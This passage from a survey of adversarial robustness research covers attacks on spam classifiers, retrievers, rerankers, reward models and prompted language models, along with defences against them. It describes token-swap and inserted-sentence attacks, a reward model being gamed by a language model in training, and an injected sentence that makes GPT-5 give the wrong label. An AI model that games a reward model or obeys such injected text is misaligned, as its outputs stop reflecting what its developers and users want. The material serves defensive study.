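for some constant $c$. Doubling $D$ multiplies $A$ by $2^s$. In the main plot, for Pythia on Spam, every slope was below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled the training computation would raise the attacker's cost by only 41%. An attacker who also doubled their computation would have more than they needed, and would succeed more than 2% of the time.

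A slope below 1 means that the attacker's compute grows more slowly than the defender's, not that it is smaller. $c$ determines which side uses more at any given point. The defender trains only once, while an attacker who runs a new search for every email uses more compute each time. An attacker who finds one string that works on many emails, like the universal triggers described earlier, would need much less.

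With the same amount of adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues project that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually require more compute than defending it.

There are several reasons to treat this projection as a hypothesis:

- It extends a trend beyond 12 billion parameters, and the largest Pythia models trained for only five rounds, which leaves few points from which to judge their slopes.
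- The validation sets had 500 texts, so a 2% success rate means about ten successes. Chance alone could easily move that figure to 1% or 3%.
- The horizontal axis counts only adversarial training. A defender who chooses a larger model also pays more for pre-training and for every email the model classifies.
- The main plot uses the same attack in training and testing. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attack changed.

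Better defences could also change the balance between attackers and defenders. Howe and colleagues note that searching for perturbations in a model's internal vectors takes less computation than searching for tokens, which might raise the slope. Their results are good evidence that attackers had the advantage at every model size tested, though only weak evidence that larger models will eventually reverse that advantage.

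### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied transfer across a wider range of attacks. Their models score texts instead of labelling them. A retriever finds passages relevant to a search query by comparing vectors, and a reranker orders the results by reading the query together with each passage. A reward model scores a language model's answers, usually so that developers can train the language model to give better ones. The main experiments used a BERT retriever, a 0.6-billion-parameter reranker and a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

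Most of the attacks are meant to push an irrelevant passage to the top of the results or make a bad answer score higher than a good one. They change characters and words at random, swap tokens using HotFlip's gradient method, or use words generated by ModernBERT. Another attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a good answer and succeeds if the score rises.

For three of the training methods, Tamber and colleagues altered each training text and penalised the model if its score went up. With $s(x)$ as the score of the original text and $s(x')$ as the score of the altered one, the added loss is

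$$w \cdot \max(0,\; s(x') - s(x))^2$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the training. If the score rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the penalty is $0.04w$. If it falls, there is no penalty. The altered texts had random character and word edits, HotFlip swaps or inserted text. Two other methods used embedding-space perturbations found by PGD, and paraphrases that the model had to score like the originals.

The table shows attack success rates against the reranker, with the average number of search steps in brackets. A failed search counts as 512 steps, the maximum.

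| Training | Character and word edits | HotFlip swaps | Words from ModernBERT | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% |
| Character and word edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% |
| HotFlip swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% |
| PGD | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.2% |
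| Paraphrases | 95.9% (114) | 98.3% (55) | 94.5% (88) | 21.1% |
| Combination | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.3% |

Training on either random edits or HotFlip swaps made the other attack succeed less often, but did not help against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text almost eliminated that weakness but did not help against the other attacks. Even with the strongest training on random edits, which lowered the success rate of those edits to 30.2%, inserted sentences succeeded 23.4% of the time, slightly more often than against the ordinary model. Training on paraphrases helped least, so Tamber and colleagues left them out of the combined training.

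Combining the other four methods gave the broadest protection. It more than doubled the number of random edits an attacker needed and kept nearly all the benefit against inserted sentences. For the reward model, it lowered the success rate of random edits from 93.3% to 62.7%, of HotFlip swaps from 95.3% to 64.7%, and of inserted sentences from 2.33% to 0.03%. Attacks using words from ModernBERT, which the training didn't include, still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%. Average performance on ordinary tasks rose slightly for the retriever and reranker and fell by 0.4 points for the reward model.

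These success rates are high partly because the attacks may make hundreds of changes and don't have to keep the text similar to the original. In one example, for a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic, the search turns half of a passage about trees into text about coffee, drugs and muscles. The changed passage is still a poor answer, but it is more relevant than the original. The number of steps is therefore a better guide to the gain than the success rate.

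A smaller search budget would have made the training look much more effective. A 128-step search succeeded 9.3% of the time against the retriever with the strongest training on random edits, and 72.2% of the time against the ordinary retriever. With 512 steps and more candidates at each step, the success rates were 78.0% and 99.7%.

Tamber and colleagues also tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that, as far as they know, had no adversarial training. Random edits succeeded 86.0% of the time against the model with 1 billion parameters, 57.3% against the one with 3 billion and 84.0% against the one with 8 billion. Inserted sentences succeeded most often against the largest model. Larger models were not reliably more robust, as with Howe and colleagues' spam classifiers.

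A language model in training can also act as an adaptive attacker on its reward model by finding answers that score highly without being good, which developers call reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had the strongest combined training. Gemini 3 Flash, as judge, preferred the second copy's answers 46.5% of the time and the first's 42.5%, with ties in the rest. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original Llama, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. The gain is modest, but it carried over to an attacker that the reward model had not faced in training.

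### Large language models as classifiers

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested 121 language models on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, prompting the models instead of fine-tuning them. The table gives the average of the two scores for four model families.

| Family | Scores by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1B: 36.2; 3B: 43.9; 8B: 56.9; 70B: 67.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 54.2; 4B: 62.1; 12B: 68.6; 27B: 67.3 |
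| Gemma 4 | E2B: 53.0; E4B: 61.1; 26B: 70.1; 31B: 75.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B: 52.2; 4B: 65.1; 27B: 69.8; 122B: 69.2 |

Scores in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families rise quickly among the smaller models and then level off. Among the proprietary models, Gemini 3 Flash scored 77.2, GPT-5 mini 71.6, Grok 4 Fast 70.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 61.6. These scores have the same limits as the AdvGLUE results discussed earlier, because they cover only altered texts and nobody chose those texts to fool these particular models.

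Deniz and colleagues also report that training a model to imitate a larger model's reasoning can greatly reduce its robustness. Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9, but a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6. A similar version of Qwen 14B scored 7.9. They argue that imitation made the models' probabilities too extreme, so small changes to a text could flip the answer.

A simpler explanation may be that the model that scored 2.6 often gave no usable label, perhaps because its reasoning ran past the limit of 2,048 tokens. The tasks have two or three possible labels, so even guessing should score at least 33%. Deniz and colleagues found that the imitation had greatly changed the models' internal vectors for adversarial texts, but this doesn't show that the altered words caused the errors. Running the same models on the unaltered texts would help show whether they did. A third model trained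 on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, based on Qwen3 8B, scored 65.6, so such training doesn't always cause a collapse.

Attacks designed for smaller classifiers also work on large language models. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) searches for a small set of words that keeps the predicted label the same when other words are changed at random. In the film-review phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the search selects "great" and "character". The attack then replaces those words with synonyms, using only the predicted labels. Liang and colleagues found that prompted models were highly vulnerable and that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B was more robust. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the comparison may not hold for much larger ones.

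An attacker may not need to search for adversarial texts on the target model at all. *From Insight to Exploit* attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on four classification tasks, and its texts also fooled models not used in the attack. *SEP-Attack* (2026), which also relies on transfer between models, targeted Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. These prompted models are much larger than BERT, but they classified only 75% to 82% of unaltered AG News items correctly, compared with about 94% for a fine-tuned BERT.

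Prompting also creates a weakness that BERT doesn't have, because the model may treat part of the text as an instruction. Li and Shan (2025), in *Semantics as a Shield*, analysed results for 200 film reviews, each with an added sentence asking for the wrong label. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 47.5% for GPT-5, but only from 90.5% to 85.0% for the older GPT-4o. However, Li and Shan had only summary results and could not verify which model versions had produced them.

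Li and Shan also examined a defence that replaces "positive" and "negative" with other labels, such as "happy" and "sad". Compared with prompts that used the ordinary labels and the same number of examples, that pair raised GPT-5's accuracy under attack by 11.7 points and lowered GPT-4o-mini's by the same amount. At least one of eight label pairs helped seven of the nine models, but Li and Shan identified the best pair only after seeing the results. An attacker who knew the new labels could also ask for them by name.

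### Does extra reasoning help?

Some language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which takes more computation at run time. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that this extra computation can reliably improve robustness, but the evidence for classification is less encouraging.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested how well models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families could tell malicious prompts from ordinary ones. Every model scored worse on a combined measure of precision and recall when its reasoning mode was on. This comparison is useful because it varies the reasoning setting within the same model. But the test covered only short reasoning, with a budget of 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude and the "low" setting for GPT.

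The written reasoning may also have little effect on the label. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that individual steps were necessary for the answer less than 18% of the time in most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4. For DeepSeek-R1 models, steps were necessary 36% to 40% of the time on film-review sentiment and 83% to 84% on AG News. Reasoning might therefore help more with some tasks and models than with others, though this experiment did not use adversarial texts.

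The most favourable recent result concerns resisting a user's pressure, which is a different task from reading altered text correctly. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) compared nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, with GPT-4o. Eight of the nine stuck to their answers more consistently than GPT-4o when a user repeatedly challenged them. The models differ from GPT-4o in many other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause.

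Reasoning can't easily recover information that an earlier step has lost. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified attacked images from descriptions written by another model. When that model was easy to fool, giving Claude up to 16,000 tokens for reasoning did not improve robustness. A classifier that reads the text directly might benefit more from reasoning, since it can reread it.

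Tamber and colleagues put an irrelevant, violent outburst in front of a medical passage, and GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting still gave the passage the top relevance score. They argue that a lower score or a refusal would have been better, though the passage still answered the query. This single example can't show how often this happens.

The newest proprietary models that Deniz and colleagues tested on altered texts were mostly small, fast versions, such as GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results don't show how robust those companies' largest models are.
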